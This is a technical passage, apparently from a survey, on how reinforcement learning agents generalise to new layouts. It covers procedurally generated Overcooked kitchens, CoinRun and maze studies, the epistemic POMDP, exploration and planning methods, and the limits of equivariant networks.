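# # # # #     # # # D #     # S # D #     # S # D #     D 2 . P

# O S #
```

Players can't face diagonally, so they can't reach the corners, which leaves ten usable walls. If all eight objects go on these walls, there are 10! / (2⁴ × 2!) = 113,400 ways to arrange them, and 30 ways to place the players. Even this tiny floor plan gives 3.4 million kitchens before any are rotated. Larger floor plans allow far more, and Jha and colleagues put the total at up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷.

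Players can't earn any reward in an impossible kitchen, so training on one wastes time. Jha and colleagues prevent this in steps 2 and 4, which always leave one full set of objects within reach. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) instead generated 6,000 kitchens of 7 by 5 squares, then used A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, to check that the players could get to the objects.

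### Early evidence from Zelda and CoinRun

In 2018 it was still common to test agents on the levels they had trained on. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this could be misleading. One of its test games was a simple version of Zelda, in which the player must find a key and leave through a door without being killed by enemies. The level generator for this game draws a maze, removes some walls at random, and adds the player, key, door and enemies.

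Some agents trained on one or more of the game's five human-designed levels, numbered 0 to 4, while others played a new generated level in every episode. The table gives their average scores after 60 million training steps.

| Training levels | Human level 0 | Human level 4 | New generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Human levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
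| A new generated level each episode | 2.40 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
| None (random moves) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| *Highest possible score* | *8.00* | *8.00* | *6.87* |

Agents trained only on level 0 came close to the highest possible score on it, but did worse than random on level 4. Justesen and colleagues conclude that such agents memorise sequences of actions. Agents trained on generated levels did best on new levels from the same generator, though they reached only about half the possible score. On level 4, even agents trained on just four levels beat them. Variety in training helped with the kind of level the generator produces, but the generator didn't produce levels much like level 4.

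In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how many training levels an agent needs to generalize to unseen ones, a year before they introduced the Procgen benchmark. They designed CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the far end. The game generates each level from a seed. The generator picks one of three difficulties, which affects the number and size of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear.

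Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. They repeated the experiment five times with two kinds of network, one with three convolutional layers and one deeper. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
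|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. The gap shrank steadily as the number of training levels grew, and almost disappeared with an unlimited supply. The agents with unlimited levels each played about two million different ones, none of which appeared in the test. The deeper network did better on new levels after training on 4,000 levels than the three-layer network did with an unlimited supply.

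Results from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of the game, are a clearer sign that agents switch from memorising levels to learning general skills. Agents trained on 100 levels scored an average of 14.0 on those levels. The training score fell to 10.4 with 1,600 levels, as one would expect if more levels were harder to memorise. It rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply, while the score on new levels climbed from 2.2 to 15.9. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that agents trained on more levels are more likely to learn skills that work across all of them, which also improves their training scores.

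Agents needed more training layouts to generalize in mazes than in CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues generated loop-free mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares and let the agent see only the 9 by 9 squares around it, so it needed memory to explore well. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, they solved 99% and 87%, and the two rates came within a percentage point of each other only at 64,000. The researchers question whether the LSTM, the recurrent network they used for memory, suits such tasks.

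The training method also affects how many layouts an agent needs. In *Latent learning* (2025), some agents learned to navigate a grid by copying an expert, and 100 maps were enough for them to generalise. Reinforcement learning agents trained on 3,072 maps, and their test results fell sharply when they had only 100.

### New kitchens and new partners

Jha and colleagues built their kitchen generator to test whether training on varied layouts also prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners. Agents for cooperative games often train by self-play, with the same policy controlling both players. The two copies can develop arbitrary habits that other partners don't share. A common remedy is fictitious co-play (FCP), in which an agent trains with many self-play partners, including copies saved early in their training. These agents usually train on a single layout.

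In Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), proposed by Jha and colleagues, the agent trains with only itself as a partner, but the layout changes from episode to episode.

The first test used a small game on an open 5 by 5 grid. Two agents start on opposite sides and each earn 3 points for every step in which they stand on different goal squares, with a 1-point penalty per step. In one training run, the red agent may learn to take the upper goal and the blue agent the lower one, while in another they may learn the reverse. If red from the first run is then paired with blue from the second, both go to the upper goal and neither earns the 3 points.

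An ideal partner, or oracle, would respond perfectly to either habit. In a game of 100 steps, it would lose 3 points in the three steps it takes to reach its goal, then gain a net 2 points on each of the other 97, for a total of 191. A player who stood on the right square throughout would score the maximum of 200, so the oracle's normalised score is 191/200, or 0.955.

Jha and colleagues trained the self-play and FCP agents on one fixed layout, and the CEC agent on random starting points and goals that excluded that layout. Then they paired each agent with partners from separate training runs. The self-play agents failed even on the layout they had trained on. The FCP agents did better there, but not when the goals and starting points changed. The CEC agent scored 0.931 on the fixed layout, about 2.5% below the oracle, and 0.966 on 100 other new layouts.

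CEC also outscored the population-trained agents in two harder versions of the game, though with lower scores than in the original. When each agent could see only the 3 by 3 squares around it, CEC scored 0.74 on new layouts and the population-trained agents 0.61. In the other version, a second pair of goals gave the agents more ways to succeed. CEC scored 0.404 on the fixed layout and the population-trained agents 0.251, although CEC had not trained on that layout and they had. On new layouts, the scores were 0.446 and 0.005. The method also depends on memory. In the original game, a CEC agent without a recurrent network still had a negative score after 300 million training steps.

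### Training on generated kitchens

Jha and colleagues trained each Overcooked agent for 3 billion steps. Their simulator runs up to 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor, so training an agent takes at least five hours. Even if the kitchen changed at every step, an agent would see fewer than one in 38 million of the possible kitchens.

The experiments compared CEC with self-play, FCP and E3T. E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random and an extra network learns to predict the partner's moves. These three methods trained separate agents for each of the five original kitchens, while CEC trained only on generated kitchens, with the originals held out. In the tests, agents again worked with partners from separate training runs.

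On the five original kitchens, CEC scored higher on average than all three methods, even though their agents had trained there. On 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero every time, while CEC still did well. Jha and colleagues suggest that agents trained on one kitchen learn instructions such as "go to the third square from the left and interact", which are useless once the objects move. A CEC agent has to learn to find the onions and carry them to a pot.

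The zeros show that a memorised solution can fail completely, but they don't provide a fair comparison of methods, because the FCP and E3T agents had no varied kitchens to learn from. For a better comparison, Jha and colleagues also trained E3T agents on generated kitchens. These agents scored 58.1 on the 100 new kitchens, where ordinary E3T agents had scored zero, but only 28.2 on the five originals, where CEC scored 130.5. The random partner and the changing kitchens together made training noisier, and Jha and colleagues think this combination needs larger networks and longer training.

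The test kitchens also resembled CEC's training kitchens. The 100 new ones came from the same generator, so they were in-distribution. The five originals were held out, but every generated kitchen used one of their floor plans, so CEC had trained on all five floor plans with the objects in other places.

Jha and colleagues then trained copies of a CEC agent for another 100 million steps, a thirtieth of the original training, with each copy on one of the original kitchens. This raised their scores on those kitchens with new partners. But the specialised agents averaged 41.7 on the 100 new kitchens, less than CEC had scored before the extra training, so they had lost part of what CEC had learned from training on varied kitchens.

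### Playing with people

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play with the agents, 40 in each of two original kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. CEC, which had never seen either kitchen, earned more with human partners than self-play or FCP agents did, but less than E3T agents, which had trained on the kitchen they played in. Some participants also played with self-play and FCP agents that had trained on a different kitchen. Those agents couldn't do the task and were the most frustrating partners.

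People nevertheless preferred CEC to E3T. They rated it the most adaptable, consistent and enjoyable partner, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person can lower the score when that person plays badly. Varied training brought CEC's score close to that of the best specialised method, but below it. CEC's scores were still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

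A later study from the same research group, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), found that varied layouts don't always prevent private habits. It used a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. CEC agents handled new goal positions well with a familiar partner, but did much worse with a new partner. This may be because an arbitrary habit can apply to every layout. "Always meet at the left-hand goal" works wherever the goals are, but only if the partner does the same.

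Zhang and colleagues therefore combined both kinds of variety. They trained six CEC agents, then trained a seventh to cooperate with them, and with copies saved earlier in their training, on changing layouts. The seventh agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In the meeting game, it scored about twice as much as CEC when both the partner and the goals were new. In Overcooked, it beat CEC on 100 held-out kitchens, where five methods that train on a single kitchen failed again. It also earned more than CEC in games with 73 human participants. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with E3T, and it requires far more training than CEC, since all seven agents train for 3 billion steps.

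Having language models write policies as code is now another promising route to good teamwork in Overcooked, alongside training on generated kitchens. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), these policies cooperated better than trained agents on a newer version of the game.

### The rotation inside the generator

Jha and colleagues rotate half of their kitchens by 90° so that an agent that has learned to cook in a wide kitchen can also manage in a tall one by swapping left and right for up and down. Other researchers build equivariant networks for the same reason. The agents therefore train with rotation augmentation as well as a variety of layouts.

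The generator places objects at random in a rectangular kitchen like the small one above, so it is equally likely to produce a given kitchen, its mirror images and its half-turned copy. The augmentation turns half of the kitchens by 90°, which makes all eight rotated and mirrored versions equally likely. A network equivariant to the square's symmetries treats these eight versions alike by design.

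Rotation alone is unlikely to explain CEC's success. One kitchen has at most eight such versions, while CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels still failed on a third of new levels. But rotation may have reduced the number of kitchens CEC needed, or improved its final score. The FCP and E3T agents trained on kitchens that were neither rotated nor otherwise varied, so comparing them with CEC can't separate the effect of rotation from that of other variation. That would require training one set of agents without rotation. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues, whose generator also varies the orientation, report such a test.

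## The case that new layouts call for planning and exploration

Some researchers start from the failures that remain after training, such as those on new CoinRun levels. A network's first guess on an unfamiliar layout will sometimes be wrong, whatever symmetry the designer built in and however many layouts it trained on. On this view, the agent has to solve each new layout on the spot, by planning ahead, remembering what it has tried and looking for the information it lacks.

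### A wrong move, repeated

Suppose an agent starts at a dead end in a maze it has never seen. One of its four moves is open, and the other three run into walls and leave it where it was. The agent receives a picture of the whole maze, which is enough to determine the right move, but its network sometimes misjudges unfamiliar pictures. Over many such mazes, the open move is the agent's first choice 64% of the time, its second choice 16%, its third choice 16%, and its last choice 4%.

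A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state always tries its first choice. That move fails in 36% of the mazes. The picture then stays the same, so the policy repeats the move until the episode ends. The table compares this policy with four other ways of using the same network.

| Policy | Average number of failed moves |
|---|---|
| Always the first choice, up to a limit of 20 moves | 7.2 |
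| Random, all moves equally likely | 3.0 |
| Random, in proportion to the chances above | 3.0 |
| Random, in proportion to the square roots of those chances | 2.24 |
| Each move in order of rank, without repeating any | 0.6 |

The last policy fails once when its second choice is the open move, twice when its third choice is, and three times when its fourth choice is, so it averages 0.16 × 1 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.04 × 3 = 0.6 failures. It has to remember which moves it has tried. The square-root rule is the best an agent can do without that memory. An agent that picks the open move with probability q fails 1/q − 1 times on average. The sum of these averages, each weighted by the probability p that the move is open, is lowest when q is proportional to √p.

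The example adapts a task from Ghosh and colleagues, who used pictures of clothing instead of mazes. Their agent had to name the type of garment, lost a point for each wrong answer and kept seeing the same picture until it got the answer right. They trained it on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. On new pictures, the agent either answered correctly at once or gave the same wrong answer at every step. A variant that guessed at random after its first mistake did better, as did one that worked by elimination. All three performed equally well in training, so the researchers could not have predicted this difference from the training scores.

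In a maze, an agent can also get stuck in a loop of several squares. If moves have fixed results and the policy is deterministic and memoryless, an agent that returns to a square it has left will repeat the same circuit for the rest of the episode.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo to explain why ordinary training produces such policies. The robot can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But it may misread maps in new zoos. If it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that was the second-best strategy in every training zoo.

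The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observable in the usual sense. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to interpret new maps, because its training zoos are consistent with many different ways of reading them. Ghosh and colleagues model this with a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent cannot see part of the state. They call their version the epistemic POMDP, since the hidden part is something the agent has not learned. It works as follows:

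1. Start with a prior probability for each environment M that might be the true one. Here M means the rules for all layouts together, including those the agent has never seen.
2. Update these probabilities with the training evidence D, to get P(M | D).
3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment from P(M | D) and keep it until the episode ends. The agent sees its state in that environment, but not which environment it is in.

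If the prior is correct, a policy's average return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for the POMDP is therefore also the best for unseen layouts, given what the agent could have learned from training. In general that policy needs memory, because each result within an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. The best memoryless policy may have to choose actions at random.

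A policy that is optimal in almost every environment can still do badly on average. For example, if a switch earns 1 point per press in 99% of the possible environments and loses 199 points per press in the other 1%, always pressing it is optimal with 99% probability but loses an average of 1 point per step. An agent that presses it half the time loses an average of half a point. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such cases exist however small the chance of the bad environment is.

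Another of their proofs uses two switches and two equally likely environments. The first switch earns 1 point in one environment and loses 2 in the other, and the second does the reverse. Either switch loses half a point on average, so an agent without memory should press neither, although in both environments one of the switches is worth pressing. An agent with memory can press one as a test, learn from the reward which environment it is in, and earn 1 point on every later step. With γ = 0.9, the test loses half a point on average and the later steps are worth 9 points.

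The argument depends on uncertainty that remains after training. If a single policy is optimal in every environment consistent with the training evidence, the agent can follow it without working out which environment it is in. More training layouts bring an agent closer to having such a policy, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that with enough zoos the robot would learn to read maps. Their case is strongest when there are few training layouts, which is also when built-in symmetry helped most.

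### Acting on disagreement

Nobody can compute P(M | D) exactly for a game played from images, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels, and penalises each policy for differing from the group. To act, the agent takes the highest probability that any of the four policies assigns to each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If all four give "left" 0.9 and "right" 0.1, the agent goes left 90% of the time. If two of the four give the opposite figures, it goes each way half the time. The agent therefore acts at random mainly where the training levels don't settle which action is best.

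Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. LEEP did better on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about equally well in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO got worse on new mazes as training went on and ended below its untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline. But LEEP has no memory of failed moves, so it can only approximate the randomised policies in the table above, but not elimination.

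*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) replaces the random moves with deliberate exploration. Its algorithm, ExpGen, trains several agents to collect reward and a separate policy to explore. In a new level, ExpGen follows the reward-seeking agents when they agree on an action and explores when they don't, to try to reach a place where they agree again. The reasoning is that a policy for exploring a maze is harder to memorise than a route to one goal, so it should carry over better to new mazes. With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new Maze levels and 74% of new Heist levels, the best results on those games at the time.

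### Exploring more of the same layouts

Exploration can also help during training. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent which keeps exploring its training environments picks up knowledge that it doesn't need there but can use in new ones. Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts at one of the four tips of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training layouts has a different starting tip and background colour. An agent that sees only the best routes can learn a rule such as "if the background is blue, go right", which works in training but fails when the colour changes. If the agent also visits the other tips in each layout, it sees every colour with every correct move, so colour no longer helps it choose a move. In their test, a PPO agent mastered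 the four training layouts but failed on a white background, while an agent trained from all the tips handled it.

Exploration has a cost, however. An agent usually estimates the value of a state partly from its estimate for the next state. When it explores, it often lands in states where it has not tried the moves its own policy would make, so these estimates are poor, and training on them can teach it new false patterns. Weltevrede and colleagues designed Explore-Go to avoid this. At the start of each training episode, the agent does the following:

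1. It draws a number of steps at random, between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. For that many steps it explores, ignoring any reward.
3. It treats the square where it ends up as the start of the episode, and tries to reach the goal from there in the normal way.
4. It trains its main policy only on the experience from step 3.

In the nine-square maze, this would give the agent six starting squares instead of one, with the same walls and goal. The agent then practises reaching the goal from each of them, so its value estimates for those squares become accurate.

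Weltevrede and colleagues tested the method in Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. They trained agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 whose combination of doorways and goal did not occur in training. Explore-Go improved the test results of both DQN and PPO, even though its exploration steps counted towards the training total and so left the main policy less data to learn from. A DQN agent that explored throughout training saw more of the layouts than the Explore-Go agent, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on new layouts. This result fits the proposed trade-off, though Weltevrede and colleagues note that the comparison does not isolate that trade-off. Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze based on the video game Doom, where the agent sees only what is in front of it.

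An earlier version of the work, *Explore-Go* (2024), reported improvements in some Procgen games but not in others. Most of the successes come from tasks where the agent must reach a particular place. The agent also doesn't explore at test time. Explore-Go gets more variety out of a fixed set of layouts, so the argument for it is close to the case for varied training.

### What planning added to MuZero

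Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, made the first broad test of whether planning helps on unseen levels. They trained agents on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and scored them on new levels, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). To separate the effects of planning and of learning a model, they compared MuZero with simpler agents. One had the same network but learned only Q-values. Another also learned a model of the game but did not use it to plan. They also gave the full MuZero an extra training task that did not depend on reward, which was either reconstructing the picture, telling whether a later picture could follow from the present one (contrastive learning), or predicting its own future internal state.

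| Agent | Average score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a learned model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with picture reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive learning | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

MuZero beat Q-learning by 0.14, but 0.09 of that came from learning a model, which improves the network's internal representation even if the agent never plans with it. The other 0.05 came from using the model, both in training and in the search before each move. The extra training tasks added up to 0.14 more. When Anand and colleagues decoded the agent's internal state in the game Chaser, they found that ordinary MuZero's state soon lost the player's position as it predicted ahead, while the version that reconstructed pictures kept it.

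The extra tasks barely improved on plain MuZero with 10 training levels, but helped a great deal with 100 or more. A planning agent still needed varied layouts to learn a good model.

The benefits carried over poorly to new tasks. Anand and colleagues tested the agents in Meta-World, a set of exercises for a simulated robot arm, on exercises with new goals, such as pushing an object instead of picking it up. After training on ten exercises, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those exercises. On new ones it succeeded in only 26.5%, compared with 6.8% for Q-learning. After training on 45 exercises, MuZero succeeded in 17.7% of attempts at new ones and Q-learning in 10.8%. Picture reconstruction made almost no difference. One likely reason for the poor transfer is that the agent did not know what earned a reward in the new exercise, and planning cannot help much until it finds out. A new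 maze is easier in this respect because the goal looks the same as it did in training.

### Newer planners in unseen mazes

More recent planners have shown larger advantages on new layouts. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded a simulated ball moving at random through a few mazes, without rewards, and trained six methods on the recordings. Five learned a policy directly, while the sixth, PLDM, learned to predict how each action changes the ball's situation. To reach a goal, PLDM encodes images of the current situation and the goal as latent states, then searches for the actions predicted to bring the ball closest to the goal. It takes the first of these actions and plans again.

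All six methods solved a single fixed maze every time. With only five training mazes, PLDM was the only method that reliably solved new ones, and its lead grew as the test mazes became less like the training ones. Random movement is enough to learn that walls stop the ball, which is true in every maze, but a policy has to learn which way to go, and that depends on the whole layout.

In the same study, PLDM had the lowest success rate of the six methods in a simple two-room environment with a fixed layout and plenty of good data. It reached the goal 80% of the time, while the best method never failed. Testing PLDM also took about 100 times as long, because it has to search before each move.

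Long routes add a further difficulty because each prediction builds on the last, so small errors accumulate. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second model to PLDM that predicts many steps at once. The agent uses it to choose an intermediate target, then plans single steps towards that target with the original model. After training on 25 mazes, the agents were tested on 20 new ones. The table gives the percentage of goals reached, by the length of the shortest route in squares. HIQL and GCIQL learn policies directly, and HIQL also sets intermediate targets.

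| Method | 5–8 squares | 9–12 squares | 13–16 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIQL | 85 | 40 | 33 |
| HIQL | 88 | 73 | 48 |
| PLDM | 100 | 84 | 44 |
| PLDM with two levels | 100 | 95 | 83 |

On the longest routes, ordinary PLDM did slightly worse than HIQL. Planning regained its advantage there only when the planner used shorter chains of prediction.

### Computing for longer on a larger maze

A network can also solve a new layout at test time without an explicit search. Some recurrent networks apply the same block of computation to a maze repeatedly, so a user can run them for longer on a harder maze. Researchers call solving harder mazes this way logical extrapolation. These networks learn from solved examples, rather than by reinforcement learning, to turn a picture of a maze into a picture of the shortest route.

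*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* re-tested two of them, DT-Net and PI-Net, which had trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares. With 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved every test maze, including 100 mazes of 99 by 99. PI-Net solved nearly all mazes up to 59 by 59, but fewer at larger sizes. Judged only by how they handled larger mazes, both seemed to have learned a general method.

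For DT-Net the method appears to resemble dead-end filling, which walls off every dead end, except the start and goal, until none remain:

```
maze         after filling     maze with loops
S . .        S . #             S # G
# . #        # . #             . . .
. . G        # . G             . . .
```

Filling the dead ends in the first maze leaves only the route. The maze on the right has no dead ends, so the procedure returns it unchanged and finds no route. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, DT-Net gave the same answer as dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when that answer was wrong. More repetitions did not help on mazes with loops.

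The networks stopped matching dead-end filling when the start was not at a dead end, unlike in training. Dead-end filling solves such mazes easily, but on 9 by 9 mazes DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. Adding some mazes with loops to the training set greatly improved results overall, even when each wall had only a 1% chance of being removed. But networks trained on more loops became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Extra computation at test time therefore helped only with the one kind of change that suited the learned procedure.

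### A plan depends on its model

Supporters of the other two views can reply that planning still depends on generalisation, because the agent's model must be accurate on the new layout. If the model is wrong about a new maze, the agent may plan a route through a wall. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) included this condition in its hypothesis that planning improves results in unseen settings given a good model. Standard MuZero plans before every move, yet it did much worse on rotated maps than the equivariant version.

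*Before We Adapt* tested models directly by training two kinds in one room of a Four Rooms task and measuring their errors in the other rooms, where the rules of movement were the same. Errors grew as the agent moved further from the training room when the input was its position on the map, but were much more stable when the input was its distance from nearby obstacles. These distances don't change when a room shifts across the map, so the argument for symmetry applies to the model too. The agents did not reliably discover such an invariant description for themselves. The distance input was also a favourable case, because the researchers chose it to be insensitive to shifts.

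A model can also fail in places that the agent has seldom visited. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model became less accurate for policies unlike the ones that had collected its training data. A search that strays from the agent's usual behaviour relies on the model's least accurate predictions, which limits how far planning can improve the policy. Exploration and varied layouts both broaden the training data. Where a reliable map exists, a designer can avoid learning a model for route-finding. Jestel and colleagues, for example, took a robot's directions from a conventional path planner.

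Another answer is to correct the model during play, though this is no longer zero-shot transfer. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, built a model called WARC for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. They trained it on some games and measured how well it predicted the effects of 69 rules in other games. With its weights fixed, WARC learned to predict few of them. When it updated its weights after every move, it reached 70% average accuracy on half the rules within 36 occurrences of each, and on 62% of the rules within 100. Paired with a fixed exploration program, it tripled that program's official score for efficient play, and most of the gain came from the weight updates.

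WARC also uses ideas from the other two views, since it starts from experience of many games and trains on each move in four orientations. It still made more errors when the layout changed. Onoda and colleagues let it learn on the first level of a game, froze it and tested it on the second, which has the same rules in a new arrangement. Its predictions there were less accurate than for unfamiliar moves on the first level, slightly so when the player pressed keys and much more so when the player clicked on objects.

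## What the symmetry guarantee leaves open on a new layout

The symmetry guarantee covers only layouts that are transformed copies of layouts seen in training. Equivariant MuZero also did well on maps that were not rotations of its training maps, but an equivariant agent can fail on such maps. It can also fail when a layout breaks the symmetry, because the built-in constraint then forces it to treat different situations alike.

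### No equation links one orbit to another

The two inputs in the equation f(g x) = g f(x), x and g x, always belong to the same orbit. Each layout belongs to exactly one orbit, because if two orbits shared a layout, the transformations could carry any member of one to that layout and from there to any member of the other, making them a single orbit. The equation therefore never relates layouts from different orbits.

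It follows that anyone can build an equivariant function one orbit at a time:

1. Pick one layout x₀ from each orbit.
2. Choose the output f(x₀). The only restriction is that a transformation which leaves x₀ unchanged must leave f(x₀) unchanged too.
3. Fill in the rest of the orbit with f(g x₀) = g f(x₀).

Any choices in step 2 give an equivariant result, and the choice for one orbit doesn't affect any other. So if a finite training set misses an orbit, there are two equivariant functions that agree on all the training data and disagree on that orbit (Patel and Soltanalian, 2026, *The Structure Gap*). The exception is an orbit where step 2 leaves no choice. For example, if an agent stands at the centre of a cross with a goal at each tip, a quarter-turn changes nothing, so an equivariant policy has to give each of the four moves a probability of one quarter.

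The nine-square maze shows how close a new layout can be to a familiar one and still lie outside its orbit:

```
training     turned copy    new layout
S # G        . . S          S . .
. # .        . # #          # # .
. . .        . . G          G . .
```

An agent that is equivariant to quarter-turns and has mastered the training maze on the left has also mastered the rotated copy in the middle. The maze on the right also has two walls and a six-move route, but it is not a rotation of the training maze. There, the agent may correctly start by moving right, or it may move down into the wall. Both moves are compatible with equivariance and a perfect training score.

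The new layout is the training maze reflected in the diagonal through S. An agent that was also equivariant to reflections would choose the correct action, because the reflection turns "down" into "right". A larger symmetry group makes the orbits larger, but the argument still applies to every layout outside them.

The same freedom exists inside a network. *Generalizing Convolutional Neural Networks for Equivariance to Lie Groups* (2020) considers layers that are equivariant to rotations about a point. The points of an image fall into circular orbits, and the layer can treat each circle differently because equivariance restricts only how its weights vary with the rotation. A designer who wants each output to depend only on nearby circles has to add that restriction separately.

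### Five layouts out of 65,536

Counting orbits on a small grid gives a sense of how much lies outside the training orbits. A 4 by 4 grid in which each square is wall or floor has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible layouts. Burnside's lemma, a standard result in group theory, gives the number of orbits as the average number of layouts that a transformation leaves unchanged. A turn leaves a layout unchanged when each set of squares that it carries into one another is all wall or all floor.

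| Turn | Squares that must match | Layouts left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | none | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 |
| 90° | 4 sets of four | 2⁴ = 16 |
| 180° | 8 pairs | 2⁸ = 256 |
| 270° | 4 sets of four | 2⁴ = 16 |

The average is (65,536 + 16 + 256 + 16) / 4 = 16,456 orbits. Five training layouts belong to at most five orbits, each with at most four members, so the guarantee covers at most 20 layouts, or 0.03% of the total. Adding reflections reduces the number of orbits to 8,548 and raises the maximum coverage to 40 layouts.

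The share of layouts covered falls quickly as the grid grows. A 5 by 5 grid has 33.6 million layouts in 8.4 million orbits, and five training layouts still cover at most 20 layouts. Each extra square doubles the number of layouts, while the number of turns stays at four. Many of these grids would be useless as mazes, such as the one made entirely of wall. Discarding them removes whole orbits, because every turned copy of a useless grid is also useless, so five training layouts would still cover at most 20 of the remaining layouts.

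Within the orbits it covers, equivariance carries over whatever the agent has learned, good or bad. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proved this for learned models of how the world changes. If the model and the world are both equivariant, rotating a situation rotates both the prediction and the true outcome, so the error is the same in every orientation, even before training. In one test with three-dimensional shapes, the equivariant model had a relative error of about 0.43 (1 is the error from predicting no change) in both the orientations it trained on and all others. An ordinary network fitted the training orientations at least as well, but in the worst of the new ones its error was about 17 times as large.

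### What an agent needs besides symmetry

Patel and Soltanalian also calculate how well a learner could do if it had to learn every orbit separately. Suppose that the inputs fall into M equally likely groups, each with its own yes-or-no answer, and that the answers follow no pattern. After N random examples, the chance that the learner has not met a particular group is (1 − 1/M)ᴺ. It can only guess the answer for such a group, so its expected error rate is at least

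½ (1 − 1/M)ᴺ.

Some questions about the toy generator's mazes have answers that don't change when the maze is rotated. For such a question, an ordinary learner has 420 equally likely groups to learn, one for each layout, while an equivariant learner has 105, one for each orbit. After 105 random examples, the lowest possible error rate is 39% for the ordinary learner and 18% for the equivariant one. Symmetry hardly helps after only five examples, when the rates are 49% and 48%.

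Agents do much better than this in practice because the answers in real mazes follow patterns, such as that a wall blocks the way in every maze. Something other than equivariance has to carry such a pattern from one orbit to another, and an experiment in the same paper suggests what it might be. Networks were trained on 16,384 graphs with 8 nodes to decide whether a path joins two nodes, which is like deciding whether a maze has a route from start to goal. They were then given larger graphs.

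| Method | Accuracy on 8 nodes | Accuracy on 24 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 97.8% | 73.1% |
| Graph neural network | 99.97% | 95.5% |
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 100% |

Relabelling a graph's nodes doesn't change a graph neural network's answer, so the network has a built-in symmetry. But no relabelling turns an 8-node graph into a 24-node graph, so that symmetry alone can't explain generalization from one to the other. The network also updates every node from its neighbours by one shared rule, which works on a graph of any size. It has to learn this rule, whereas breadth-first search, an exact algorithm, has the complete rule from the start. The convolutional networks in maze-playing agents likewise apply the same weights at every square, so an equivariant agent's success on a new arrangement of walls may owe as much to this sharing as to its rotational symmetry.

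### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

The discussion so far has assumed that the task really has the network's symmetry. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways in which a network's symmetry can relate to its task, depending on whether the transformed input ever occurs and, if it does, whether the right answer transforms with it.

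| Type | Does the transformed input occur? | Does the right answer transform with it? | Example with a half-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | 0 is still 0 |
| Incorrect | Yes | No | 6 becomes 9 |
| Extrinsic | No | No answer exists | 4 becomes a shape that is not a digit |

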